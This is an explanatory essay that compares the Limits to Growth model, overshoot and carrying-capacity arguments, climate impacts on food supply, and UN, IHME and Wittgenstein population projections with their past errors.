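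The amount of pollution is easier to measure than the harm it does. In Branderhorst's comparison, the standard run overestimated pollution by about 59% if carbon dioxide is the measure and underestimated it by 20% if plastic waste is. By 2000, the carbon dioxide that human activity had added to the air was two or three times its 1970 level, and Turner put the modelled loss of life expectancy from pollution at 0.2%. Climate scientists expect serious harm at concentrations far below those at which World3's pollution becomes deadly. The model may well underestimate the harm from pollution, even if its pollution curve closely matches carbon dioxide levels.

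### Right totals, wrong births and deaths

World3 matches population better than any other series, and people often cite this as the model's greatest success. The standard run's population for 2000 was almost exactly right, but its birth rate was 15% too high and its death rate 40% too high, so the two errors roughly cancelled out.

The real world then had about 22 births and just under 9 deaths a year per thousand people. Raising these by Turner's percentages gives about 25 births and 12 deaths. Growth is about 1.3% a year either way, so the total comes out right. But the higher death rate means some 20 million more deaths a year than really happened, and about as many extra births to replace them. (The figures are approximate, because he scaled the real rates to match the model's in 1955.)

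The errors later stopped cancelling out. Using data from the late 2010s, Branderhorst found that the 1972 standard run's birth rate was only 1% too high, but its death rate was still 27% too high and its population was 7% too low.

Rising deaths end population growth in the standard run, while in the real world falling births are ending it. When Turner extended the trends of 2000, the birth rate fell to meet the death rate in about 2030, give or take a decade. That date was much too early, since births still exceed deaths by about 8 per thousand, but his projection had growth ending because births fell. He nonetheless read the data as support for a run that ends in extra deaths.

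### How the authors changed their own forecasts

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and Jørgen Randers, three of the original authors, published updates in 1992 and 2004. For *Beyond the Limits* (1992), they made fairly small changes to seven parameters. Turner describes how some of the original errors, most obviously those in births and deaths, had offset each other. The team also let technology respond to problems as they arose.

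However, the team's account of how growth ends hardly changed. In the 2004 standard run, population still peaks in about 2030 because a shortage of food and health care drives up the death rate. To get a stable population without that rise in deaths, the team had to assume that from 2002 couples everywhere wanted two children and had perfect birth control. By then, fertility in most rich countries and China had already fallen below two children per woman without any worldwide agreement.

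Randers's *2052* (2012) departed from the earlier work by forecasting with a different model. Randers had co-written the 1972 book, which underestimated how far births would fall. He now expected city life to lead women to choose smaller families, so that world population would peak at about 8.1 billion in the early 2040s and then decline. Turner read *2052* as a forecast of collapse after 2050, driven by climate change, while Herrington saw stagnation followed by a gentler decline. On either reading, population peaks because of fewer births. The forecast peak was too low, as the world passed 8.1 billion by 2024, and Randers had overestimated how fast births would fall.

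Randers then helped to build Earth4All, the model behind *Earth for All* (2022), which the Club of Rome supported for the fiftieth anniversary of the original report. The model divides the world into regions and includes inequality, social tension and climate damage. According to Nebel and colleagues, the team no longer concentrates on sharp declines in the main variables. In the model's gloomier scenario, "Too Little Too Late", warming continues, tensions rise and wellbeing falls. In "Giant Leap", governments act quickly on poverty, inequality, energy, food and the position of women. Two of the modellers, Beniamino Callegari and Per Espen Stoknes, published population paths for both scenarios in 2023.

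| Forecast or run | Population peak | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run, 1972 | About 2030 | More deaths |
| Standard run, 2004 version | About 2030 | More deaths |
| *2052* (2012) | 8.1 billion, early 2040s | Fewer births |
| Earth4All, "Too Little Too Late" | 8.6 billion, about 2050 | Fewer births |
| Earth4All, "Giant Leap" | 8.5 billion, about 2040 | Fewer births |

Population peaks lower in "Giant Leap" than in "Too Little Too Late" because women in poor countries get richer and better educated sooner, and so have fewer children. By 2100 it falls to about 6 billion, compared with about 7 billion in the other scenario. In Earth4All, unlike World3, the more prosperous world has fewer people. Both Earth4All peaks are far below the UN's central projection of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, mainly because the modellers expect births in Africa to fall faster than the UN does.

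## Whether environmental limits have only postponed a die-off

Some ecologists accept that harvests have grown, famines have shrunk and people live longer than in 1970, but still expect a die-off. They think farmers raised food output by depleting groundwater, soil and wildlife and destabilizing the climate. In their view, the population has already passed the Earth's carrying capacity and the effects are delayed, as they were for the reindeer on St Matthew Island, which were still multiplying quickly not long before the winter that killed nearly all of them.

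### The argument for an inevitable crash

The American sociologist William Catton set out this argument in *Overshoot* (1980). He wrote that people had made room for more people by taking land from other species ("takeover") and by using up stocks such as coal and oil ("drawdown"). Drawdown supports a larger population only while the stock lasts, so Catton called the extra room "phantom carrying capacity".

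Rees (2023), in *The Human Ecology of Overshoot*, gives a fuller version. William Rees is an ecologist at the University of British Columbia. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People, like other animals, multiply and use every resource they can reach unless something stops them.
2. Hunger and disease used to stop them. Fossil fuels then paid for fertiliser, transport and medicine, and the population grew eightfold in two centuries.
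3. People now use renewable resources faster than they regrow, and produce waste faster than nature can absorb it.
4. This damages the resources, so carrying capacity is falling.
5. Nothing can replace fossil fuels quickly enough and on a large enough scale.
6. The economy will therefore shrink, and the population will fall steeply this century, towards a long-term level that estimates put between 100 million and 3 billion.

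Paul and Anne Ehrlich were slightly more hopeful in a 2013 paper, *Can a collapse of global civilization be avoided?* They thought it could be avoided, but that the odds were small.

Since the 1960s, births have fallen while food per person has risen, which does not fit the claim that people multiply whenever resources allow. Rees replies that the world still gains about 80 million people a year, though the gain was 69 million in 2025 by UN figures. But he thinks eight billion people are already too many, so his argument does not require further growth and depends mostly on how badly people are damaging their resources and whether they can replace fossil fuels.

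### How the ecological footprint works

The usual evidence for overshoot is the ecological footprint, which Rees and his student Mathis Wackernagel developed in the early 1990s. It compares the productive land and sea that people's consumption requires with the amount that exists, which they call biocapacity. For a crop, the formulas are

footprint = (amount consumed ÷ world average yield) × equivalence factor

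biocapacity = area × yield factor × equivalence factor

The yield factor compares a country's farmland with the world average for farmland, and the equivalence factor compares farmland with the average for all productive land. Wackernagel's organisation, the Global Footprint Network, does similar calculations for grazing land, timber, fish and built-up land, and adds the results. The total is about 1.7 Earths and has exceeded one Earth since about 1970.

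Carbon dioxide makes up about 60% of the total. The method subtracts what the oceans absorb from the world's emissions and calculates how much forest would absorb the rest. Fossil fuels and cement release roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, of which about 7.5 billion remain after the oceans' share. At 0.73 tonnes per hectare a year, the rate the Network has used, absorbing that would take about 10 billion hectares of forest, two and a half times as much as exists.

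In 2013 Linus Blomqvist, Barry Brook and colleagues objected in *PLOS Biology* that the whole overshoot comes from carbon. Without it, the footprint is about 0.7 Earths. The total also depends on how much carbon forests are assumed to absorb. If an average hectare of forest took up twice as much, the total would drop from 1.7 Earths to about 1.2.

Rees and Wackernagel answered that carbon dioxide is a real waste product and there is no reason to leave it out. They are right, since it is building up in the air. But the figure of 1.7 Earths mostly measures climate change, expressed in hectares. People could end an overshoot caused by carbon emissions by changing their energy supply, without growing less food or having a smaller population.

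The footprint also can't detect damage to farmland. Its worldwide figures for the cropland people use and the cropland that exists are almost equal by definition, because both formulas use actual yields. If farmers empty an aquifer to grow more wheat, measured biocapacity goes up. Supporters of the footprint know about this problem. *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’* (2026), which Wackernagel co-wrote with Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, calls the footprint a minimum condition for sustainability. That is reasonable, but it makes the footprint little help in predicting when food might run short.

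### Planetary boundaries

A group led by Johan Rockström proposed another measure in 2009. The group set safe limits for nine processes that keep the Earth stable, such as the climate, the ozone layer and the flow of fresh water. The limit for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million of air.

According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), people have now crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) adds that all seven are at their worst recorded levels. Only the ozone layer and aerosols, the fine particles in the air, have improved over the past decade. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), a companion to the assessment, credits the ozone layer's recovery to the international ban on the chemicals that were destroying it.

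The boundaries mark rising risk, and most compare the Earth with its state over the past 12,000 years or so. They do not measure how many people the Earth can feed. Carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s and is now about 425, and life expectancy has risen by about ten years since 1990. This doesn't show that crossing the boundary was safe, because much of the warming and nearly all of the sea-level rise are still to come.

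In 2020 Dieter Gerten and colleagues at the Potsdam Institute estimated how many people the world could feed within four of the boundaries. They found that about half of the world's food production depended on exceeding the limits for land, fresh water, nitrogen or wildlife. If farmers had kept within all four without otherwise changing their methods, they could have fed only 3.4 billion people. If the world also moved some cropland, used water and fertiliser more carefully, wasted less food and ate less meat, it could feed 10.2 billion within the same limits. Rees is therefore right that present methods overshoot these limits, but population is only one of several things that could change.

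### How many people can the Earth support?

In 1679, Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, the Dutch pioneer of the microscope, made the earliest known estimate of how many people the Earth could support. He multiplied the population of Holland by the number of times Holland would fit into the world's inhabited land, and got 13.4 billion.

For a 1995 book, Joel Cohen collected 66 estimates of how many people Earth can support. *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?* (Cohen 2024) summarises 65 of them, leaving out one of at least 10 million billion. Those from the late twentieth century ranged from under 1 billion to over 1,000 billion. Half of the 65 fell between 4 and 16 billion, and the estimates spread further apart over time. Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld reviewed 94 estimates in 2004 and found a median of 7.7 billion.

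The median estimate of human carrying capacity is not very useful, because each estimate rests on its own assumptions about technology and consumption. Cohen lists eleven questions that anyone making an estimate has to answer, including whether the number must hold through the next ice age. He doubts that the concept of human carrying capacity has much scientific content.

Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, tried to avoid these choices by using population counts alone. Ehrlich was one of the co-authors, and the lead author, Corey Bradshaw, dedicated the paper to his memory in ConservationBytes' *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026). The team fitted straight lines to the yearly growth rate r and the population N:

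r = a + bN

From 1800 to 1949, growth sped up as the population rose, much as in von Foerster's doomsday equation. Since 1962 it has slowed as the population rose, and that line reaches zero at 11.7 to 12.4 billion people, between 2067 and 2076. The team does not think the Earth could sustain so many. For a sustainable number it looked for the fastest growth before 1950, which was 1.1% in 1929–30, and derived a population of about 2.5 billion from it. (The world had only about 2.1 billion people in 1930, so the figure presumably comes from the fitted line.)

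It is hard to see why the population at which growth was fastest should be the one the Earth can support indefinitely. In 1930, people were already burning coal and clearing forests. The team's second estimate, 2.35 billion, comes from the footprint. If eight billion people use 1.7 Earths and ought to use half of one, the population is 3.4 times the sustainable level. Aiming for one whole Earth instead would give 4.7 billion, so the close match between the two estimates depends on the choice of target. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that the exact target does not matter, because with any target below one Earth, the current population is well above the sustainable level.

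They were replying to the biologist Phillip Haubrock, who had argued that growth slowed because of the demographic transition and that this is not evidence about limits. They answered that the demographic transition is only a description of what happened, and that limits can act through the cost of raising children or a sense of crowding, without any famine. But one of their examples is the Indian state of Kerala, where fertility fell to 1.8 children per woman by 1991 while incomes were modest. They attribute that fall to schooling, health services and the position of women, none of which is a shortage.

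Bradshaw and colleagues also found that life expectancy rose the whole time growth was slowing. If environmental limits did cause the slowdown, they did so by reducing births, which Malthus called the preventive check, and the population could stop growing without a die-off.

### Groundwater, soil and wildlife

The claim that farmers are using up the resources they depend on is easier to test directly, and groundwater is probably the clearest case. In 2024 Scott Jasechko and colleagues published measurements from 170,000 wells in more than 40 countries. Water levels were falling quickly in many dry agricultural regions, and the fall had sped up over four decades in about 30% of the aquifers. In some places the decline had slowed or reversed after governments limited pumping or brought in water from elsewhere.

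Yoshihide Wada and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of the world's irrigation water in 2000 came from groundwater that rain does not replace. Roughly 40% of the world's food is grown on irrigated land, so if all the crops that depend on this water failed, the world would lose about 8% of its food. Most of the loss would be in a few places, such as north-west India, Pakistan, northern China and the American High Plains.

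Rees says that people have already destroyed a third of the Earth's arable soil. The effect on harvests has been much smaller than this suggests. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2015 that erosion was lowering yields by about 0.3% a year, which would add up to a 10% loss by 2050 if it continued. Cereal yields have still been rising by a little over 1% a year.

Wild animals have suffered far more than farms. By weight, wild species now make up 4% of the world's mammals, and people and livestock make up the rest. The loss of wild animals has little immediate effect on the calorie supply, because wheat, rice and maize do not need insects to pollinate them. Marcelo Aizen and colleagues estimated in 2009 that losing all animal pollinators would cut total crop output by 5% to 8%, with much larger losses of fruit, nuts and some vegetables.

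### Climate change and harvests

*Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren, Nath and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines how much warming will reduce world food production. Earlier studies mostly assumed that farmers would adapt either perfectly or not at all. The researchers used harvest records for six staple crops in 12,658 regions. They compared yield losses from extreme heat across regions and treated smaller losses as a sign that farmers had adapted. This let them account for farmers' actual adaptations without listing each method.

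They project these changes in average yields, compared with a world without further warming:

| Emissions | 2050 | End of the century |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, without adaptation | −8.3% | −12.7% |
| Moderate, with adaptation | −7.8% | −11.2% |
| Very high, with adaptation | about −8% | −24% |

With very high emissions, crop yields would fall by 41% in the richest farming regions and by 28% in the poorest. Farmers in places like the American Midwest have chosen the varieties that yield most in a mild climate, and these do badly in heat. Rice yields would hardly fall, because rice benefits from warmer nights. These figures come from Viglione (2025), in *Staple crops yields face ‘substantial losses’ in warming world*, and from Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt*.

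Hultgren and colleagues estimate that each further degree of warming reduces world crop production by about 550 trillion kilocalories a year, or 120 per person per day. The study's senior author, Solomon Hsiang, compares three degrees of warming to everyone on the planet giving up breakfast. The per-person figure implies a population of about 12.6 billion, roughly the 2100 population in the development scenario the team used. For today's 8.3 billion people, the same loss comes to about 180 kilocalories per person per day.

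Jyoti Singh, a crop modeller at Columbia University, told Viglione that the method's main limitation is its reliance on past data, which cannot cover everything that might happen in future. It could miss new heat-resistant crops or weather that no farmer has yet faced. According to *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes*, some cropland near the equator will move into climates where farmers now grow none of the 30 crops it studied, even if warming stops at 1.5 to 2 °C. Farmers elsewhere may clear more land to make up for lower yields, which would harm wildlife and release more carbon.

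### The food margin

These losses would cause mass starvation only if the world had no food to spare. The food supply provides nearly 3,000 kilocalories a day per person, and the average person needs about 2,350. Most of the difference is food that people throw away. The crops that people don't eat are a larger reserve. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that 36% of the world's crop calories went to animals, which returned about a ninth of them as meat, milk and eggs. Another 9% went to fuel and industry. *Is domestic agricultural production sufficient to meet national food nutrient needs in Brazil?* cites an estimate that Brazilian farms could feed 10.6 people per hectare but delivered food for 5.2.

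The table compares possible losses with this reserve. The figures are rough because they come from applying the crop shares to Cassidy's total of about 4,250 kilocalories grown per person per day around 2000.

| Kilocalories per person per day | |
|---|---|
| **Possible losses** | |
| Two more degrees of warming | 360 |
| Crops grown with groundwater that rain does not replace | 340 |
| Soil erosion to 2050 | 420 |
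| **Food the world could use differently** | |
| Food that shops, restaurants and households waste | 570 |
| Crops for fuel and industry | 380 |
| Calories lost in feeding crops to animals | 1,360 |

The losses come to about 1,100 kilocalories and the reserve to about 2,300. If harvests never grew again, a population of 10.3 billion would also have about a fifth less food per person than today's. Together, the losses and population growth would use up most of the reserve, but only if yields stopped rising for good, and yields in many countries are still far below what is attainable. In 2012 Nathaniel Mueller and colleagues estimated that closing the gap between actual and attainable yields would raise output of most major crops by 45% to 70%. Cereal yields in sub-Saharan Africa are still less than half the world average.

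This margin does not protect everybody. Farmers in rich countries will keep feeding maize to cattle if they can outbid poor families for it, as richer Bangladeshis outbid farm labourers for rice in 1974. Trade can carry surplus food to places where harvests have failed, but only to people who can pay. Slow environmental damage is therefore likely to raise food prices and cause more deaths among the poor long before the world as a whole runs short of food.

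The projected deaths are serious but far below the scale of a die-off. *Global climate change and human health* quotes an estimate that by 2050 climate change will cut food per person by 3.2% and cause 529,000 extra deaths, mostly through poorer diets. That is less than 1% of the deaths that now occur worldwide each year. *Disability-adjusted life years due to chronic and hidden hunger* projects that climate change will add nearly 10% to the growth in years of healthy life lost to hunger between 2010 and 2050, and finds that investment in farming could offset this.

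### Several bad harvests at once

Most of these projections describe average years. Sudden shocks are more dangerous than slow decline because people cannot change their diets or breed new crops in a few months. According to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*, nine regions produced 56% of the world's wheat and maize and 73% of its soybeans in 2012. As the climate warms, heat and drought are more likely to strike several of these regions in the same year.

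A small drop in harvests can cause a large rise in prices. Before wheat prices tripled in the early 1970s, world grain output had fallen by only about 3%. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which output of maize falls by 10%, soybeans by 11%, and wheat and rice by 7% each. In the scenario, wheat, maize and soybean prices rise to about four times their long-term average, and riots break out in several regions. The same year, a British and American task force estimated that a harvest shock that then had a 1% chance of occurring in any year could have a chance of more than 3% by 2040.

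The world could probably get through one year with a 10% cereal failure, which would be about 300 million tonnes. Stocks are around 900 million tonnes, and animals eat more than a billion tonnes a year. However, China holds at least half of the stocks and might not share them, and governments often ban exports when prices rise, as India did with wheat in 2022. Two or three failures in a row would be much worse, especially if a war or an energy crisis also cut off fertiliser. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the food shock after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the oil shock after the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz began in February 2026, as evidence that trade exposes nearly every country to shortages elsewhere. Wheat prices jumped in 2022 but returned to their earlier level within months.

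Studies of much larger shocks have projected billions of deaths. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because smoke would block sunlight and cut the world's crop calories by about 90%. Nothing in the research on warming, soil or groundwater points to a loss nearly as large and fast.

### Where the disagreement lies

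Most critics of Rees accept that people are warming the climate, draining aquifers and destroying wildlife, and that current farming methods can't continue forever. Rees and Bradshaw accept that people are living longer. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can replace what they are using up before it fails.

Energy matters most, because fertiliser, irrigation and transport all depend on it. Rees calculated that wind and solar supplied only about 2.3% of the energy consumers used, and concluded that the switch from fossil fuels had barely started. Wind and solar have grown quickly since, from 10% of the world's electricity in 2021 to about 15% in 2024, but emissions from fossil fuels were still rising slightly. Rees also argues that a successful switch would be worse than a failed one, because cheap clean energy would let people go on destroying the rest of nature. Because he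 expects a collapse whether or not the switch works, his forecast is very hard to refute.

Some of this damage could take more than a century to affect the food supply, so a good record so far does not rule out a die-off. But a die-off this century would require food output to fall faster than farmers, traders and governments could respond, over several years and in most of the main growing regions. Signs of that would include cereal yields that stop rising worldwide for a decade, stocks that do not recover between bad harvests, and falling life expectancy in many countries without a war or a pandemic. None of these has happened so far.

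## When the peak will come: population projections and their errors

Most demographers expect world population to stop growing this century because women are having fewer children, but they disagree about when. The United Nations puts the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect about 9 billion in 2056. Both forecasts start from nearly the same population today. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many children women will have over the next few decades.

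### How demographers build a projection

The standard approach is the cohort-component method. It keeps a separate count of men and women at every age and moves each count forward one year at a time, using this equation:

population next year = population now + births − deaths + immigrants − emigrants

Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 29. If 0.5 per 1,000 die during the year, 99,950 of them reach 30. If 300 more women of that age arrive than leave, the country has 100,250 women aged 30 next year. If women aged 29 have 100 babies per 1,000, this group has about 10,000, of whom about 4,880 are girls. The demographer does the same for every age, adds up the births, and starts again from the new population. Thirty years later, those girls are having children themselves.

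The United Nations has projected countries this way since 1963. It starts with the 1950 population of each of 237 countries and areas, adjusts past birth, death and migration rates until the results agree with the censuses, and then projects the population to 2100. The arithmetic adds no error, so a projection is as good as the rates it uses. Over long periods, birth rates matter most.

### How the UN projects fertility

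The UN's statisticians model the fall from high to low fertility separately from what happens afterwards. While fertility is falling, each year's drop depends on the current level. Fertility usually falls fastest soon after the decline begins and more slowly as it nears replacement. The statisticians estimate each country's pace from its own history and from the history of countries that have already passed through the same level. Where the decline has barely begun, as in Niger, nearly all the information comes from other countries.

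The model treats the decline as over once fertility has dropped below 2 and then risen in two successive five-year periods. After that, fertility drifts towards a long-run level, m:

next year's fertility = m + ρ × (this year's fertility − m) + a random error

ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the gap closes. If ρ were 0.98, a country with a fertility rate of 1.0 and a long-run level of 1.6 would take about 34 years to get halfway, to 1.3.

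The value of m differs between countries, and the model bases it on 39 countries where fertility has already risen from a low point. Their average for 2100 is 1.62 children per woman, with a 95% range of 1.33 to 1.85. Earlier UN projections assumed 1.85. The model then draws 2,000 possible paths for each country, and the average of these paths is the "medium scenario" that newspapers quote.

The United Nations projects that fertility in the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked will rise slowly to 1.4 children per woman by 2100, about a quarter of a child more than if it stayed at its 2023 level. It bases this rise partly on past recoveries in fertility and partly on an expectation that young people will find it easier to have the children they want.

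The weak point is the choice of the 39 countries, because a country can qualify even if its fertility rose and then fell again. Japan is on the list because its fertility rose from 1.26 in 2005 to 1.45 in 2015, but by 2024 it had fallen to about 1.15. Finland and China are also on the list, and both now have lower fertility than before their recoveries. South Korea, Thailand and Singapore, where fertility has kept falling, are not on the list, so they do not affect the long-run average.

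However, the assumed recovery in these shrinking countries has little effect on the world total. The UN expects them to have 15 million births in 2024 and 11 million in 2054, and its projected share for 2100 implies 7 to 8 million. Removing the recovery would reduce births by about 80 million by 2100, less than 1% of the world population. The assumed long-run level matters much more for India, Indonesia and the countries of Africa, where most of the world's future parents will live.

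### The main projections compared

The UN usually publishes a new revision of its population projections every two years, according to Alexander and Raftery's *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections*. But the UN still lists the 2024 revision as its flagship report beside publications from 2026, and press reports such as Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (July 2026) still use its figures. The table compares the 2024 revision with three other projections, with 95% ranges in brackets.

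| Projection | Peak (billions) | Peak year | 2100 (billions) | Long-run fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 2024 | 10.3 | about 2084 | 10.2 (9.0–11.4) | about 1.8 in 2100 |
| Wittgenstein Centre, 2023 | 10.1 | about 2080 | 9.9 | 1.75 after 2100 |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 | 2064 | 8.8 (6.8–11.8) | 1.66 in 2100, later lowered to 1.59 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | about 9 | about 2056 | – | 1.0 to 1.8, depending on the region |

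The Wittgenstein Centre, a group of demographers in Vienna, sorts people by education as well as age and sex in its projections. Women with more schooling have fewer children, so the results depend on how many girls will stay in school. In 2014 the Centre projected about 9 billion people in 2100. It has since raised that figure to 9.9 billion, while the UN has lowered its own, and the two now nearly agree.

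A 2020 forecast from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington attracted attention because it had world population peaking two decades earlier than the UN now expects. The forecast, published in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, 2020), also had fertility below replacement in 183 of the 195 countries in 2100. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* (Bhattacharjee, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) lowered IHME's forecast of world fertility in 2100 from 1.66 to 1.59 children per woman.

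IHME forecasts cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same year have over their lives. *Net benefit of smaller human populations to environmental integrity and individual health* explains that this measure is steadier than the total fertility rate, which dips when women put off having children. But the paper considers the measure less important than the assumptions about schooling and contraception that IHME uses to predict cohort fertility. More than a hundred demographers signed a critique of IHME's study, objecting that it relied on so few causes and gave implausible results for some countries.

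Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to recover very little. They guess that it will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, and they think only very religious societies will keep it at 1.8. They admit that nobody knows whether it will recover, since no one has seen rates this low before.

### What a fifth of a child does

A rough calculation shows how far fertility drives these differences. About 4.2 billion babies were born between 1995 and 2025. Each later generation is larger or smaller than the one before by a factor q, which is its fertility rate divided by 2.1. If everyone lives to 80 and generations are 30 years apart, the population in 2105 consists of two full generations and two thirds of another:

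population in 2105 = 4.2 billion × (q₁ + q₁q₂ + ⅔ × q₁q₂q₃)

Here are the results for three paths of world fertility.

| Path | 2025–55 | 2055–85 | 2085–2105 | Population in 2105 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the UN's medium scenario | 2.15 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 10.6 |
| Close to IHME's latest fertility forecast | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| About half a child below the UN | 1.7 | 1.45 | 1.35 | 6.8 |

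The answers are within about 5% of the published projections. The UN and IHME fertility paths differ by only about a fifth of a child per woman, but the difference compounds with each generation and leads to a gap of 1.7 billion people. This takes time, and the UN notes that its projections agree with those of Wittgenstein and IHME until about 2050.

The assumed fertility rate matters even more after 2100. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) reports a projection by the demographer Samir KC that extends the Wittgenstein scenarios to 2300. With long-run fertility of 1.75 children per woman, the population falls to about 4.2 billion by then. Across his four scenarios, it ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The highest projection is 16 times the lowest, compared with 1.6 times in 2100. *Long-term population projections* gives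 similar scenarios and states that they only describe what would happen if fertility followed a chosen path.

### Is a peak in the 2050s plausible?

In the UN's low scenario, women everywhere soon have half a child fewer than in the medium one, and world population peaks at about 9 billion in the mid-2050s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect almost exactly the same peak. Newer birth records have so far lowered the estimate of world fertility by only about 0.03 children per woman, so the two may seem to be extrapolating a great deal from a small gap.

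World fertility has fallen from about 2.6 births per woman in 2010 to about 2.2 now, or 0.025 a year. The UN expects the decline to slow to well under 0.01 a year, with fertility reaching 2.1 in the late 2040s. If fertility kept falling at the pace since 2010, it would reach about 1.45 in 2056. That would bring births down to roughly 95 million a year, about the number of deaths the UN expects by then, and the population would stop growing at a little over 9 billion. Forecasting a peak in the mid-2050s therefore amounts to assuming that the decline will not slow much.

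The UN expects fertility declines to slow near replacement level because they usually have in the past. But fertility in Latin America recently fell through that level without slowing, and the UN has repeatedly lowered its population projection. In 2019 it expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and no peak before then. According to Voronoi, a data graphics site, the 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition moved the peak to 2084. A peak of between 9 and 10 billion in the 2060s or 2070s seems more likely than one at either the UN's central date or 2056.

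### How well past projections did

UN projections made decades in advance came close to the actual population in 2000, which was about 6.17 billion.

| Source | Year made | Forecast for 2000 (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 1957 | 6.28 | 2% too high |
| UN | 1963 | 6.13 | 1% too low |
| UN | 1968 | 6.49 | 5% too high |
| *The Limits to Growth* | 1972 | about 7 | 13% too high |
| UN | 1973 | 6.25 | 1% too high |

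The figure in *The Limits to Growth* left little room for birth rates to fall. The UN's demographers expected them to fall in poor countries, though the decline had hardly begun in most of those countries. Their projections were a considerable success, and Ehrlich and the Paddocks could have consulted them.

The UN's first projection, from 1951, did much worse. It put the 1980 population at no more than about 3.6 billion, but the actual figure was more than 4.4 billion. The UN had poor data for most of the world and did not foresee how quickly death rates would drop in poor countries. The worst error thus came when population trends were changing, which made past trends a bad guide.

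Total population is easy to forecast a few decades ahead because more than six in ten of the people who will be alive in 2055 have already been born, as have most of the mothers of the rest. Only about one in ten of the people who will be alive in 2100 has been born. If a forecast overestimates fertility by 10%, its total is only about 4% too high after 30 years but about 20% too high after 80. The UN's good record up to 2000 is therefore weak evidence that its forecast for the 2080s will be accurate.

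### Why single countries are harder

Errors for different countries also tend to cancel out in the world total. In 2000 a US National Research Council panel examined earlier projections by the UN and other agencies and found that projections for single countries were wrong by about 5% on average after five years and about 17% after thirty.

The UN's own revisions show how much cancelling goes on. These are projected populations for 2100, in millions.

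| Country | UN, 2019 | IHME, 2020 | UN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,065 | 732 | 633 |
| India | 1,450 | 1,093 | 1,505 |
| Nigeria | 733 | 791 | 477 |
| Pakistan | 403 | 248 | 511 |

In five years the UN cut its projection of China's future population by about 430 million and Nigeria's by more than 250 million, and raised Pakistan's by over 100 million. Its projected world total fell by only 6% or 7%. The UN's latest projection for China is lower than the one in the IHME study that seemed radical in 2020.

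The most persistent mistake has been to predict a recovery in fertility that did not come. South Korea's statistics office has published a new long-range projection every few years, and in each one it expected fertility to rise from its level at the time.

| Published | Latest fertility rate at the time | Long-run rate in the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| 2016 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
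| 2019 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| 2021 | 0.84 | 1.21 |
| 2023 | 0.78 | 1.08 |

The long-run rates apply to the 2040s and later, so nobody can test them yet. But in 2016 the office expected fertility to stay near 1.2 for the next few years, and by 2023 it had fallen to 0.72. The 2023 projection was then too low, at 0.65 for 2025, when the actual rate was about 0.8.

Japan's government demographers did much the same for longer. In 1986 they expected fertility to settle at 2.0 children per woman, in 1992 at 1.8, in 1997 at 1.61 and in 2002 at 1.39. In 2006 they stopped assuming a recovery and projected 1.26, just before fertility began to recover. They raised their assumption to 1.44 in 2017, when the recovery was already fading.

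Britain's Office for National Statistics has also lowered its long-run fertility assumption, which was 1.89 children per woman in its 2014-based projections. The latest set uses 1.22 for the low variant and 1.62 for the high one, which puts the main assumption at 1.42. Resilience's *Stubborn Expectations* (2024) compares six UN fertility projections made between 2010 and 2022 and makes the same complaint about the UN.

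The forecasters reasonably expected recoveries, because the yearly fertility rate should rise again once women stop postponing births further. This happened in much of Europe in the 2000s. In South Korea and Japan the delay lasted longer, and many women who had put off having children never had any.

Fertility in one country is also hard to predict because it can change within a few years, as it did in Iran in the 1990s, and nobody has a reliable theory of when it will. Death rates are easier to predict because they usually fall gradually, and the number of women of childbearing age is known 15 years ahead.

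### What the probability ranges leave out

The UN puts the probability that world population will peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier, and this estimate could still change considerably. Its 95% range for the population in 2100 is 9.0 to 11.4 billion, less than half as wide as IHME's. The UN's ranges have held up so far. In 2014 its statisticians gave an 80% range of 9.6 to 12.3 billion for 2100, which includes the present central figure of 10.2 billion.

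The United Nations states that its projection ranges ignore uncertainty about the size of today's population and about present death and migration rates. That matters for countries like Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which have not held a census in decades. Since 2022 the ranges have included uncertainty about past birth rates.

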